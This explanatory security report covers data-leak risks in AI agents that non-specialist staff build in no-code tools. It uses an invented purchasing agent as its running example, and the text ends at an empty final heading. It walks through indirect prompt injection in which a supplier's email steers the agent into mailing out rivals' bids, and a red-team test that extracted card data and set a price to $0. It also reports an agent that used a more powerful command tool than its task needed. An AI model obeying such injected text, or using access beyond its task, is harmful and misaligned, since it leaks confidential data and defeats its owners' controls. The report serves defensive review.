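# Security of AI agents built by ordinary staff: how harmless settings combine into ways for data to leak

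## What staff-built agents are and how data can leave through them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step, such as which files to search, which record to change or whom to write to. Microsoft Copilot Studio and similar "no-code" tools let an employee make one by describing the job in ordinary language and picking items from menus. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio overview* says this requires no data scientists or developers. Braintree, a firm that sells advice on such agents, says in *Who answers for the AI agent your team built last week?* (2026) that a simple one takes an afternoon to build.

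In this report, a *staff-built agent* is an agent built in a tool of this kind by an employee who is not a software or security specialist. That employee is the *builder* (Microsoft's term is "maker"). The builder makes perhaps a dozen choices, and the company's rules may permit every one of them. Together, those choices can still let a stranger take company data without breaking in or guessing a password, because text the stranger wrote can steer the agent.

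### The parts a builder puts together

The *model* produces text and picks the next step. The vendor supplies it, and the builder can at most choose one from a list. The *instructions* are a few paragraphs describing the job, written by the builder. *Knowledge sources* are the files, sites or tables that the agent may search to answer a request. *Connectors* are ready-made links that let the agent read from or act on another system, such as email or a customer database. The home screen in Microsoft's *Tour your agent in Copilot Studio* lists Instructions, Knowledge, Tools and Triggers side by side. Nothing on the screen indicates that a choice under one heading changes the risk of a choice under another.

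A *trigger* starts the agent without a request from anyone. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, an event in another system (a new file, a changed table row, a fixed interval) makes the trigger send the agent a message called a payload. The payload contains the event's content and, usually, instructions for using it. For a changed table row, the default instruction is just to use the content. Microsoft suggests that builders with several triggers put their detailed directions in the payloads and keep the general instructions short. The model then receives the builder's directions and the event's content in one message, which matters a good deal when the event is an email from outside, because an outsider wrote that content.

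The remaining choices are credentials and sharing. An *entitlement* is an account's permission to read or change something. An agent that runs on the *user's credentials* has the entitlements of whoever is using it, while one that runs on the *builder's credentials* has the builder's entitlements no matter who is using it. According to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*, triggers can use only the builder's credentials. *Sharing* determines who can talk to the agent and where, such as in Microsoft Teams or on a public website. Builders must work within the *data policy*, an administrator's rule on which connectors they may use and which they may use together. In later sections, an "allowed" setting is one that the data policy and the company's other rules permit.

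### The purchasing agent

Every section uses the same invented example, with invented numbers. An analyst in a purchasing department spends much of each morning answering emails from suppliers asking when a tender closes, which form to send, or what has happened to an invoice. The analyst builds an agent to answer these emails.

| Setting | The purchasing agent (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| Task | Answer suppliers' emails |
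| What starts it | Mail arriving; 80 colleagues can also chat with it |
| Credentials | The builder's |
| Data sources | 12,000 files that the analyst can open; a supplier table; old mail |
| What the task needs from the files | 300 of them; 40 of the others hold rival suppliers' bids |
| Entries for outside text | Emails, attachments, web pages |
| Exits | Email replies; web requests; images or links in answers shown to staff |

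Nothing in the table is unusual. Microsoft's *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio*, a workshop for beginners, has students build an agent that starts when new mail reaches an Outlook inbox. The gap between 12,000 files and 300 is ordinary too. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes how employees get access to far more than anyone intended, through sites open to the whole company, public links, and group memberships that no one has looked at in years. People make little use of most of that access, because finding the interesting file would take days of dull searching. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, told John that companies' permission systems relied on this difficulty, and that agents do not get tired. The agent can search the 40 files of rivals' bids as easily as any others, even if the analyst has never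 opened them.

A reviewer who asked about each setting separately would hear a sensible reason for it. The forms and tender notices are scattered across many folders, so the analyst gave the agent access to all of those folders. Suppliers send attachments, so the agent has to read them. It has to work when the analyst is at lunch, so it runs on the analyst's credentials.

### Why an email can give the agent orders

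A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly produces a likely next token. Before the purchasing agent's model runs, the software joins the analyst's instructions, the supplier's email and the file search results into one such sequence. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison writes that everything gets "glued together" and concludes that models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. He coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this.

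Security staff usually compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the typed text to the database in a form that it can never execute. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that the comparison misleads people into expecting a similar cure. A programmer can keep instructions separate from data in a database, but a language model only predicts the next token and has no such separation. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that uses a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. The tool treats that line as a command, even though the candidate has no access to the tool.

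This is called *indirect prompt injection*, in which an agent reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. In this report, *outside text* means anything the agent reads that someone outside the organisation could have written. Much of the literature calls this "untrusted content". For the purchasing agent, every supplier's email is outside text, and so is any PDF attached to it.

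Model developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each stretch of text in tags that label it as the user's words, the model's own reasoning, or the output of a tool. They also train the model to give tool output no authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports a test in which the model internally identified its own reasoning by the style of the text, and the tags had little effect. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity while it read identical web text inside different tags, so that a probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran the probes on an ordinary conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct tags, 83% with every tag removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags.

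Ye and colleagues found that the same confusion was correlated with successful data theft. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the probes measured the least confusion to 70% when they measured the most. A separate test gives stronger evidence that the confusion helps attacks succeed. One of their attacks imitates the model's reasoning, and when they reworded the imitation to keep its argument but remove its style, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

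How far this account of the model's internals holds is less settled. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) warn in *Readable Before Actionable* that a signal a probe can read may not be the one that controls the model's next action. In their tests on Qwen models, edits that changed behaviour in one channel carried over poorly to others. The practical conclusion for a reviewer doesn't depend on settling this question. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes labels, separators and written warnings as useful engineering, but says they "do not create a hard security boundary".

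Newer models resist prompt injection better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against the most resistant model to 8.5% against the least. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor. The article also reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic describes another model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust to date on an external test of the same kind.

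These numbers don't settle how safe a staff-built agent is, partly because the risk depends on which model it runs on. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models, found an average attack success rate of 19.6%, with 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.9% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Both are small, cheap models that a cost-conscious department might pick. A very low score may also mean that the test has become too easy, rather than that the model is very safe. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses that those tests no longer could. And the purchasing agent's inbox accepts mail from anyone, so an attacker who fails can reword the message and send it again.

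### The lethal trifecta and the unapproved path

An agent can leak data to an attacker when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Willison's post of 16 June 2025 named this combination the *lethal trifecta*. If any one of the three is missing, the theft fails because the attacker has nothing to steal, no way to give the agent instructions, or no way to get the data out.

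The third ingredient is the easiest to miss. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request. He also counts links that a user clicks and images that are loaded, since loading an image means contacting the server named in its address, and that address can carry data. In this report, an *exit* is any means by which data the agent holds can reach someone outside, whether or not anybody intended it as one. An *exfiltration path* is the whole chain from private data, through an agent that outside text can steer, to an exit.

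Willison had by then collected dozens of examples of working attacks on commercial products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and ChatGPT. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data left by, though the model remained as easy to trick as before. But a vendor can do this only for combinations of tools it ships, and Willison argues that it cannot protect users who combine tools themselves. Willison was writing about people who connect tools to an assistant through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections, but a builder choosing connectors from a menu is in much the same position. Sharbat (2025), in *A Copilot Studio Story 2*, describes data exfiltration through a customer-service agent on Microsoft's platform. Sharbat wrote it for Zenity, which sells protection against such attacks and so has a reason to look for them.

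The purchasing agent has all three ingredients. Suppose a supplier bidding for a contract emails a routine question and adds a paragraph of instructions for the agent. The trigger passes the email to the model, which treats the added paragraph as part of its task. The model searches the analyst's files for competing bids, which the analyst is entitled to open, finds some among the 40, and puts the prices in its reply. The reply goes to the supplier, as the agent's replies are supposed to. No colleague has clicked on anything, and the log shows the agent reading files and answering an email, both of which it is allowed to do. Security engineers call such a program a *confused deputy*, because a caller with little authority has tricked it into using its own greater authority.

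The supplier's theft needs only the tools that the analyst gave the purchasing agent. File search and email reply are both there by design, and the model decides when to use them and what to put in them. Microsoft writes on its page on triggers that "Agents only act based on their author's design and instructions," which seems to rule out the theft. That sentence is true in the narrow sense that an agent can only choose among the actions its builder defined, so injected text cannot add a tool that the analyst left out.

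A path of this kind is *unapproved* when every setting on it was allowed but no reviewer considered the path itself. This is different from a forbidden path. If a reviewer had traced the route from the bids to the reply, the company might have accepted it or moved 40 files. Instead, someone approved the mailbox trigger and someone approved the file access, but no one reviewed the route that joins them.

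### How many of these agents there are

Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (February 2026) gives the firmest figure, but also the least informative one. It draws on the company's own usage records for agents that customers built in Copilot Studio or the simpler Agent Builder. More than 80% of Fortune 500 companies had at least one such agent active during the last 28 days of November 2025. An agent counts as active if it is in production and has had at least one exchange with a user, or run at least once on its own, in 28 days. A company with one little-used agent therefore counts the same as a company with 5,000 busy ones. The records also don't show whether ordinary staff or the IT department built an agent.

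For who builds them and what they reach, the most direct source is a survey that Clutch ran in September 2026 among more than 1,100 full-time workers. Tilo (2026), in *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds*, gives the results:

- 64% had tried to build an agent, and 95% of those had succeeded.
- 91% of those who succeeded said that their agent could reach company data. Customer data led the list at 73%, followed by internal documents at 51%, employee or HR information at 49%, and financial records at 33%.
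- 49% said that an agent had sent something it should not have, such as an email or message, and 42% that one had deleted or changed something it should not have.

An earlier survey of workers, Hicklen (2026), was done by the content marketing manager of Clutch, a marketplace where companies look for agencies to hire. It appears on a page that invites readers to compare AI firms. Clutch gains if readers conclude that everyone is building agents and that many need help, though that doesn't make the numbers false. The answers are also self-reported, and nobody checked the agents. Multiplying the survey's percentages together gives about 55% of full-time workers who have built an agent with access to company data, which is hard to believe of the workforce as a whole.

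Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (June 2026) gives reason to doubt Clutch's figure. In Section's survey, 13% of workers reported building AI automations, and fewer than 10% could say even roughly what an agent is. The two surveys asked different questions three months apart, and Section's chief executive gives no sample size. Still, if most people can't define an agent, many of the builders in Clutch's survey may have meant a saved prompt in a chatbot. The true share of workers who have built something like the purchasing agent is probably well below Clutch's figure, but neither survey is enough to determine it.

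Tilo's account leaves it unclear whether the 49% who reported a wrong message are a share of everyone in the survey or only of people with a working agent. A wrong message also need not be a leak, let alone an attack, since a clumsy reply to a colleague would count. The figure does support the claim that many of these agents can send messages without a person checking them first, an ability an attacker needs.

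Company approval of an AI tool seems less reassuring than it should be. *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a November survey of 400 people responsible for IT security at larger British and American companies. Of those whose organisation had suffered a data incident, 77% said a company-approved AI tool was involved. BlackFog is a security vendor, and its question covered AI tools of every kind, so the figure isn't a rate for staff-built agents.

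Clutch also asked respondents whether they knew exactly what data their agents could reach, and 74% said yes. The purchasing analyst would very likely have said yes too, thinking of the 300 files.

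## Working out whose access the agent uses

The analyst thinks of the purchasing agent as working with 300 files, because it needs that many to answer suppliers. The file store does not enforce that limit. It checks whether the account making the request is allowed to open the file, regardless of the request's purpose. A reviewer therefore has to find out which account the agent uses for each tool, since the account for the mailbox may not be the one for the files.

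### Three accounts the agent can act under

An agent can act under the account of the person using it, under the builder's account, or under an account that belongs to no person. For the purchasing agent, the choice makes this difference:

| | User's credentials | Builder's credentials (as built) | Separate account, given only the 300 files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A colleague asks in chat | Whatever that colleague can open | The analyst's 12,000 files | 300 files |
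| A supplier's email arrives | The agent stops, with nobody there to sign in | The analyst's 12,000 files | 300 files |
| Name in the file store's log | The colleague | The analyst, whoever asked | The agent |
| The analyst changes job | No effect on access | Access follows the analyst's account | No effect until someone edits the account |

When an agent uses the user's credentials, it prompts the person chatting with it to sign in the first time a tool needs a connected service. The action then runs under that person's identity. Microsoft writes that if the person lacks a permission, the agent can't perform the action for them, "by design". The log entry names the right person but may look the same as if they had opened the file by hand. Microsoft also has a kind of access token, a digital pass that one system presents to another, which names the user as its subject and the agent as its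 actor. A log that kept both names would show whether the person opened the file directly or through the agent.

When an agent runs on its builder's credentials, everyone who uses it reads data through the builder's account. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, describes this arrangement in its top ten for "citizen development", meaning software built by people who aren't developers. The entry is CD-SEC-02, account impersonation. In one of its invented scenarios, an employee builds a small application for viewing database records and connects it to the database with a personal account. A malicious colleague uses the application to read, change and delete records, and the database log attributes every query to the employee who built it. After a leak from the purchasing agent, an investigator would likewise find the analyst's name beside the bid files, and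 couldn't tell from the log whether the analyst, a colleague or a supplier's email had prompted the search.

Entry CD-SEC-03, authorization misuse, describes what can happen to such a connection over time. An analyst links an application to the customer database and gives it permission to read and write everything, because that is quicker than selecting only the sales reports. The platform keeps the analyst's refresh token, a stored credential that lets software renew its access without another sign-in, and a teammate clones the application for a different purpose. Months later, the analyst has changed roles, but several workflows still run on the analyst's account. The same could happen with the purchasing agent. If the analyst moves to finance and gains access to finance files, an agent that answers suppliers gains that access too. When a builder leaves the organization, the agent may break,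 but Microsoft warns that agents without an owner might continue to run and access data.

A separate account can read whatever an administrator has granted it. Microsoft's *Share agents with other users* mentions two versions: a service principal, which is an account for a piece of software, and a connection that a whole environment shares under an identity tied to no particular user. Microsoft also offers agents a user account without a password, which can join directory groups and inherit their permissions. If someone adds such an account to the purchasing group to save time, it could end up with access to 12,000 files again. The log will show the agent's name but not which of the 80 colleagues made the request. All 80 still share one set of permissions, so a separate account helps only to the extent that those permissions are narrow.

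Copilot Studio makes this arrangement easy to mistake because it gives every agent an identity in the company's directory, whether or not the agent has a separate account for data. According to Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*, the permissions on a newer agent's identity describe which connectors the agent may call, leaving out custom connectors and some other tools. They aren't permissions to read mail or files. A reviewer can learn the purchasing agent's name, its owner and some of its connectors from the directory entry, but the agent's permission to open a bid comes from the account behind the connection.

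Agents with separate identities can still depend on shared credentials. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026) explains that the agent identities hold the permissions while a shared "blueprint" holds the credentials, so anyone who steals those credentials may affect every agent under the blueprint. For Copilot Studio agents, Microsoft owns the blueprint and says that nobody in the customer's company, including administrators, can generate tokens with such an agent's identity.

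### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes the problem with borrowed authority. A company ran a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write its usage statistics to a system directory that also held the billing records. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills.

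Every permission check in the story gave the correct result. The compiler had authority from the company to keep statistics, and it also acted for the customer, but it could not mark which of these roles a particular write belonged to. Hardy's remedy was to send permission with the request, so that a customer who wants output in a file must hand over the right to write to it, which is possible only if the customer has that right.

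The purchasing agent has the same weakness because it runs on the builder's credentials. When a colleague makes a request, the agent acts through the analyst's account, and the file store checks only that account. The agent is a more dangerous deputy than the compiler, since the compiler's customer could redirect one output file and the agent takes requests in ordinary language for anything its tools can do. Requests can also come from text in a supplier's email, as the theft of the bids in the previous section showed.

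*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a company-wide agent for developers that has the same fault. Someone with no access to a code repository can ask the agent to fetch its contents, and the agent will do so with its own company credentials, without anyone exploiting a bug. Goel's remedy, which is close to Hardy's, is to give the agent a token limited to the user's own permissions. This reduces the excess access, but it is more work to run and can interfere with tasks when the permissions are narrow.

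BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling privileged accounts, reports seeing agents that use their builder's credentials "time and again". Its paper *Inside Copilot Studio* gives the example of an agent in the chat service Slack that answers questions about Jira, a system for tracking work. The builder connects the agent to Jira with a personal account and makes it available to all Slack users. Subcontractors with guest accounts, who normally see only a few Slack channels, can then ask about any Jira ticket the builder can open.

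### Copilot Studio's default

Published accounts disagree about whose credentials a new tool starts with. In a February 2026 post on ten common misconfigurations, Microsoft writes that Copilot Studio configures tools to use the user's credentials by default, but also that builders sometimes leave their own credentials in place "because it is the default setting of certain tools". BeyondTrust says that Copilot Studio "often selects" the builder's credentials. BeyondTrust researcher Simon Maxwell-Stewart says without qualification, in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, that the product defaults to the builder's credentials for a tool's connection.

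The two qualified statements are compatible if some tools start with the builder's credentials and others with the user's. Microsoft's "certain tools" and BeyondTrust's "often" then describe the same exceptions and differ only on how common they are. The unqualified versions can't both be right, and there is some evidence against Maxwell-Stewart's. Microsoft's *Add tools to custom agents*, as it read in June 2025, gave user authentication as the default on each tool's settings page. In January 2026 a builder on Microsoft's support forum, Duffy (2026), reported that an agent connected to the service-desk system ServiceNow didn't use the builder's access for colleagues until Duffy changed the tool's setting to "maker-provided credentials". Neither Microsoft nor BeyondTrust lists which tools start with which credentials, so a reviewer can't rely on the default and has to open each tool to check.

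For an administrator, the more important default is that each builder decides which kind of credentials to use if the company has changed nothing. According to Microsoft's current documentation on controlling credentials, builders may choose either kind unless an administrator removes one of the options. A Microsoft notice reposted by the IT firm itelio scheduled the general release of the block on builder's credentials for 25 August 2026, with the block switched off by default.

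Builders have ordinary reasons to let an agent use their own credentials. Duffy's access to ServiceNow was read-only, which seemed sufficient, and the colleagues only wanted answers. Copilot Studio warns builders who switch to their own credentials, but a builder who wants the agent to work will probably click through. Where the builder publishes the agent also limits the choice, since Microsoft supports user authentication for tools in Teams, SharePoint and custom websites, but not in mobile apps or on the demonstration website.

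The setting applies to tools, and knowledge sources can behave differently. The NHS guidance *Copilot Extensibility FAQ's* says that an agent searching SharePoint as a knowledge source requires each user to sign in, but that builders should configure tools to require this. An agent could therefore deny a colleague a file in its knowledge search, then fetch the same file through a connector that uses the builder's account. The purchasing agent uses such a connector for its files because it has to search them when no colleague is present.

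### No user stands behind an incoming email

When a supplier's email starts the purchasing agent, nobody is chatting with it, and the supplier, who is the nearest thing to a user, has no account at the company. For an agent to run unattended, Microsoft's instructions require every action that needs authentication to use the builder's credentials, as the trigger does. If one action doesn't, the agent sends a message requesting credentials, and the run ends there because nobody answers. An administrator who blocks builder's credentials therefore stops these agents altogether, as Microsoft warns.

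Microsoft advises using the builder's credentials for low-risk tasks, such as looking up a weather forecast or a support team's phone number, and the user's credentials for data that only certain people may see. Rivals' bids are plainly in the second category, but the analyst can't follow this advice because the agent answers email unattended.

Microsoft has been promising triggers that run on the user's credentials for some time, which would address this problem. Ferreira, in *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation*, reposted a notice that they would reach general availability on 2 June 2025. A later notice, which itelio reposted, announced a public preview for 30 July 2026. Microsoft's *Share Autonomous Agents to End Users (Run-Only)* (2026), a roadmap entry from July 2026, lists the preview for August 2026 and general release for January 2027.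 In the design described in Ferreira's notice, each colleague sets up and enables the shared agent, which then runs in the background on that colleague's behalf. Triggers that builders made the old way keep working as before.

Even then, the "user" is the employee who switched the agent on, and the sender of the email has no access for the agent to use. If the purchasing agent ran this way, it would handle a supplier's message with a colleague's access instead of the analyst's. That is an improvement if the colleague can open fewer files, but the supplier's text would still be directing an agent that has an employee's access.

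### Oversharing

In chat, where a real user is present, using that person's credentials stops the 80 colleagues from reading the analyst's files. The agent still isn't safe, because each colleague's own account probably has access to more than anyone intended, and the permission check allows all of it.

Bargury told John of "many cases" in which agents had revealed material information to employees who shouldn't have had access to it. His company sells monitoring for agents, but Microsoft makes a similar assessment, calling oversharing one of the most common risks for companies introducing Copilot. An agent can turn up a badly placed salary file in seconds while answering an employee's question about something else.

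John also reports a case from February 2026 in which a code error let Microsoft's Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential in users' own sent and draft folders, although the companies had policies to prevent it. The policies were the only safeguard because each user was entitled to open those emails, so a check on the user's permissions would not have blocked the assistant.

An agent can also use access its task doesn't need without an attacker prompting it. Goel gave an agent running on GPT-5.1 a task that required only reading and writing files, along with a tool for running any command on the machine. The agent used the more powerful tool in four of ten runs. Ten runs with one model can't establish a rate for other agents.

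When an agent runs with the user's credentials, malicious text from outside puts the user's data at risk rather than the builder's. If a colleague asks the analyst's agent to summarise a supplier's document that contains hidden instructions, the agent follows them with the colleague's permissions, which exposes the colleague's files but not the analyst's. The builder can also be a threat. In another of OWASP's scenarios for account impersonation, a builder makes an application that runs under its user's identity and shares it with an administrator. When the administrator opens it, the application uses the administrator's authority to raise the builder's privileges.

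### Instructions do not narrow an account

Builders often try to limit an agent by telling it what not to do. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), from the security company Tenable, describes a test of this on a travel-booking agent. The researchers filled a SharePoint file with invented customers and card numbers. They gave the agent actions to create, fetch and update a reservation, added a price list of extras such as spa days, and wrote restrictive instructions. They also chose an action that fetches a single item instead of a list, intending each customer to see one reservation at a time.

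The agent at first declined to list its tools, but it gave the name and description of every one after the researchers reworded the request. They then asked for reservations 23 to 25, and the agent ran the single-item action repeatedly and returned the card details for each reservation in one message. Tenable considers disclosing several customers' records a violation of the agent's core instruction. The researchers also got the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, because the permission to update a reservation covered the price along with the dates and the number of guests.

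The data was fake and the researchers typed their requests straight into the chat, so the test involved no hidden text from outside. The limit of one reservation at a time existed only in the instructions and in the researchers' reading of an action's name. The account behind the connection could read every row and write to the price field. Tenable doesn't state whose account that was. A real travel agency's customers would have no permissions in its SharePoint, so the builder's account or a separate one would have to supply the access. An instruction to the purchasing agent never to discuss rivals' bids would have the same weakness, because it wouldn't restrict what the account could read.

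### The purchasing agent's 12,000 files

Of the files the agent can read, 11,700 (97.5%) are of no use in answering suppliers, including the 40 files of rivals' bids.

The bids make up one file in 300, so a reviewer who checks 20 files at random has about a 6% chance of seeing even one. Someone who wants the bids can ask the agent to search for them. The reviewer should therefore sign in as the account the agent uses and run the searches an attacker would try, such as competitors' names, "confidential", "salary" and "bank details".

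The agent searches as the analyst, so each of the 80 colleagues who can chat with it has gained the analyst's access to rivals' bids, whatever their own accounts allow. The company never gave these 80 people permission to read those files. By sharing the agent, the analyst in effect gave them access, though nobody treated it that way. A permissions report on the 40 files would correctly list the analyst, but it wouldn't list the colleagues.

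### Questions and the records that answer them

The builder is a good source on the agent's purpose but a poor one on what it can access. A reviewer can ask the builder the following questions, but should rely on the records for the answers.

| Question | Record that answers it | For the purchasing agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which credentials does each tool use? | The "credentials to use" setting under each tool's additional details | The builder's |
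| Does anything start the agent without a person? | The list of triggers on the agent's overview page | Yes, incoming mail |
| What can that account open through each connector? | The connected system's permissions for the account, plus test searches | 12,000 files, including 40 of rivals' bids |
| Who can use the agent, and could they open the same data themselves? | The agent's sharing list, set against the permissions on the sensitive files | 80 colleagues, who reach the bids through the agent |
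| Could an investigator tell who asked for a file? | The connected system's audit log, matched by time with the agent's transcripts and activity record | Not from the file log, which names only the analyst |
| Who will deal with the agent when the builder changes job? | The owner in the directory, and the company's procedure for movers and leavers | The analyst is the only name on record |

Administrators can start on the first question without opening every agent by hand, using ready-made searches that Microsoft publishes for its Defender security product. Some list published agents that use the builder's authentication, and others find dormant connections that use it.

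The question about investigators needs an answer before an incident, because a company can't recover logs it never kept. Maxwell-Stewart told TechNadu that companies don't consistently turn on auditing at the data layer. Even if transcripts exist, the reviewer may be unable to read them, because Microsoft gives the necessary role only to administrators by default. On the last question, the name in the owner field may be out of date. The consultancy Simform points out that Microsoft's directory doesn't automatically check whether the person recorded as an agent's sponsor still has a working account.

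## Finding the outside text the agent reads

To find the outside text an agent reads, a reviewer needs a list of every *entry*, meaning every place where text reaches the agent's model, and who could have written that text. File permissions aren't enough because they record who may open a document, not who wrote it. The purchasing agent can read 12,000 files, a supplier table and old mail, but a reviewer can't tell from its permissions which of that material could contain an outsider's instructions.

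The analyst would probably list incoming emails, their attachments and web pages. Web search and public forms are also obvious sources for agents that use them. A lot of outside text is already stored in the company's own systems, but builders can miss it because they tend to think of outside text as something that arrives.

### The test for outside text

For each piece of text, the reviewer checks whether someone outside the organisation could have chosen the words. If so, it is outside text, no matter who delivered it or where the company now keeps it. A supplier's email is still outside text after a colleague forwards it, and so is a paragraph from a bid that an employee pastes into an internal memo. The reviewer can leave a field out of the list of outside text if suppliers can only pick a country from a fixed menu, because they can't write a sentence there.

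Gray Swan, the security-testing company that ran the public competition reported by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, uses a narrower test when it compares models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan took 85 recorded agent runs and accepted a place for an injection only if arbitrary malicious people could reasonably reach it and it had room for text of any length. A reviewer should drop both conditions. The first would exclude places that only suppliers with accounts on a company's ordering system can reach, but a supplier has more reason than most strangers to want a rival's prices. The second would exclude a 100-character field, which still has room for a short instruction.

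The reviewer can build the list from the agent's configuration:

1. Write down every trigger, knowledge source and tool, and the text that each one puts in front of the model. Include tools that only send or save things, because the model also reads the result or error message that comes back.
2. Split that text into parts. An email has a sender's name, a subject line, a body, attachments and often an older conversation quoted underneath. A table has columns.
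3. For each part, find out who first typed it, going back past any colleague or system that passed it on.
4. Apply the test. If nobody knows who fills in a field, mark it as outside text.
5. Run the agent on a few ordinary requests and compare the record of each run with the list. Any text in the record that isn't on the list is an entry somebody missed.

The last step is needed because an agent can read text that nobody told it to fetch. Google's *Focus on Agents* describes applications that passively collect context for the model, including the content of recently opened documents.

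### The entries builders overlook

| Entry | How an outsider's words get in | Purchasing agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incoming mail and attachments | The sender writes them | Yes |
| Web pages and search results | The site's owner, advertisers or commenters write them | Yes |
| Public forms | Anyone can fill them in | None |
| Fields in internal databases | Customers or suppliers typed them when they registered, ordered or complained | Yes, the supplier table |
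| Old mail | Outsiders wrote their side of it | Yes |
| Stored and shared files | Outsiders sent them, or edit them as guests | Yes, including the 40 bids |
| Calendar invitations | The organiser writes the title and notes | No calendar connected |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's developer writes them | Only if a tool comes from a third party |
| Tool results | The tool passes on text from somewhere else | Yes, from web requests |
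| Saved memory | The agent saved something from an earlier message | None set up |
| Files from another agent | The other agent read outside text and wrote it up | Possible, in any folder the analyst can open |

Suppliers probably typed some of the text in the supplier table, such as their names and delivery notes. The table still looks like internal data because it is in a company system and an employee looks after it. Dziemian and colleagues hid attacks in similar fields, with names like "message" and "review", that tools returned to the agent. Attacks on agents that used such tools succeeded in 4.82% of attempts, compared with 2.51% for coding agents. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* describes a similar risk for software teams, where attackers can put instructions in issues, comments and descriptions of proposed code changes.

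Stored files can be both valuable and untrustworthy. The company most wants to protect the 40 files of rivals' bids, but suppliers wrote them. A bidder could put an instruction in its own bid, and the agent could read it during an unrelated search. A guest can also edit a shared document after the review, even though an employee still owns it.

An instruction can also take effect some time after the agent reads it. Google gives the example of a calendar invitation with a hidden rule to open the front door whenever the user later says some unrelated word. Saved memory allows the same delay. If an agent saves a "fact" from an email, it reads that fact again in later runs, when no outsider has written to it recently and nobody has a reason to look for outside text. A reviewer should therefore treat memory as outside text whenever the agent can save to it after reading any other entry on the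 list.

Deciding which tool descriptions to list takes some judgement. A description tells the model what a tool does and when to use it, and Google warns that a deceptive one from a third party can trick an agent into harmful actions. A description written by a small developer who can change it later belongs on the list. Strictly, Microsoft's descriptions of its own connectors are outside text too, but listing them achieves little, because a company that runs its agents on Microsoft's platform already depends on Microsoft for much more than this.

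Text from another agent is the hardest entry to judge because it may no longer contain the outsider's exact words. Snyk's *Why Threat Modeling is the Best Defense for AI Agents* (2026) raises the problem of one agent's output becoming another's input. GitLab recommends having one agent read the outside text and a second act on the first one's summary. It argues that the second agent can't receive the injected commands because it never sees the original, but accepts that an injection may distort the summary. An attacker could therefore influence what the second agent reads, so it is safer to count the summary as outside text.

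The analyst's list of outside text the purchasing agent reads had three entries, and adding the supplier table, old mail and stored files brings it to at least six. User complaints won't reveal any sources a reviewer misses. In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of it, and no user is watching when the purchasing agent answers email.

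### Filters that look for injected instructions

A reviewer facing a list this long may want to put a *detection filter* in front of all of it. This is a separate model, usually a small one, that reads incoming text and flags anything resembling an injected instruction. The reviewer should check that the filter blocks anything before asking how good it is. GitLab has settings to turn scanning off, log what it finds, or block it, and the default on GitLab.com is only to log.

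The best-known evidence against relying on filters is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), which tested 12 published defences. Most had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the original tests had mainly used fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues used *adaptive* attackers, who see how each attempt fares and revise the next one. These attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against one defence, which marks trusted text with special separators, the success rate rose from about 1% with the fixed attacks to over 95% with adaptive ones.

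Four of the 12 were detection filters. The adaptive attack got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The attacking program could see each filter's confidence score, which a supplier sending emails could not. But people also got past the filters. A contest with over 500 participants produced 123 successful injections against them even under the strictest setting.

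Many of the successful texts didn't look like attacks. One presented deleting a file as a record-keeping step under a new company policy. A filter strict enough to stop that text would also stop much real correspondence, and the purchasing agent's inbox is full of requests from suppliers to look up information and send it to them. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem either. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having, because they are easy to install and they stop unsophisticated attackers.

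### Current models against attackers who adapt

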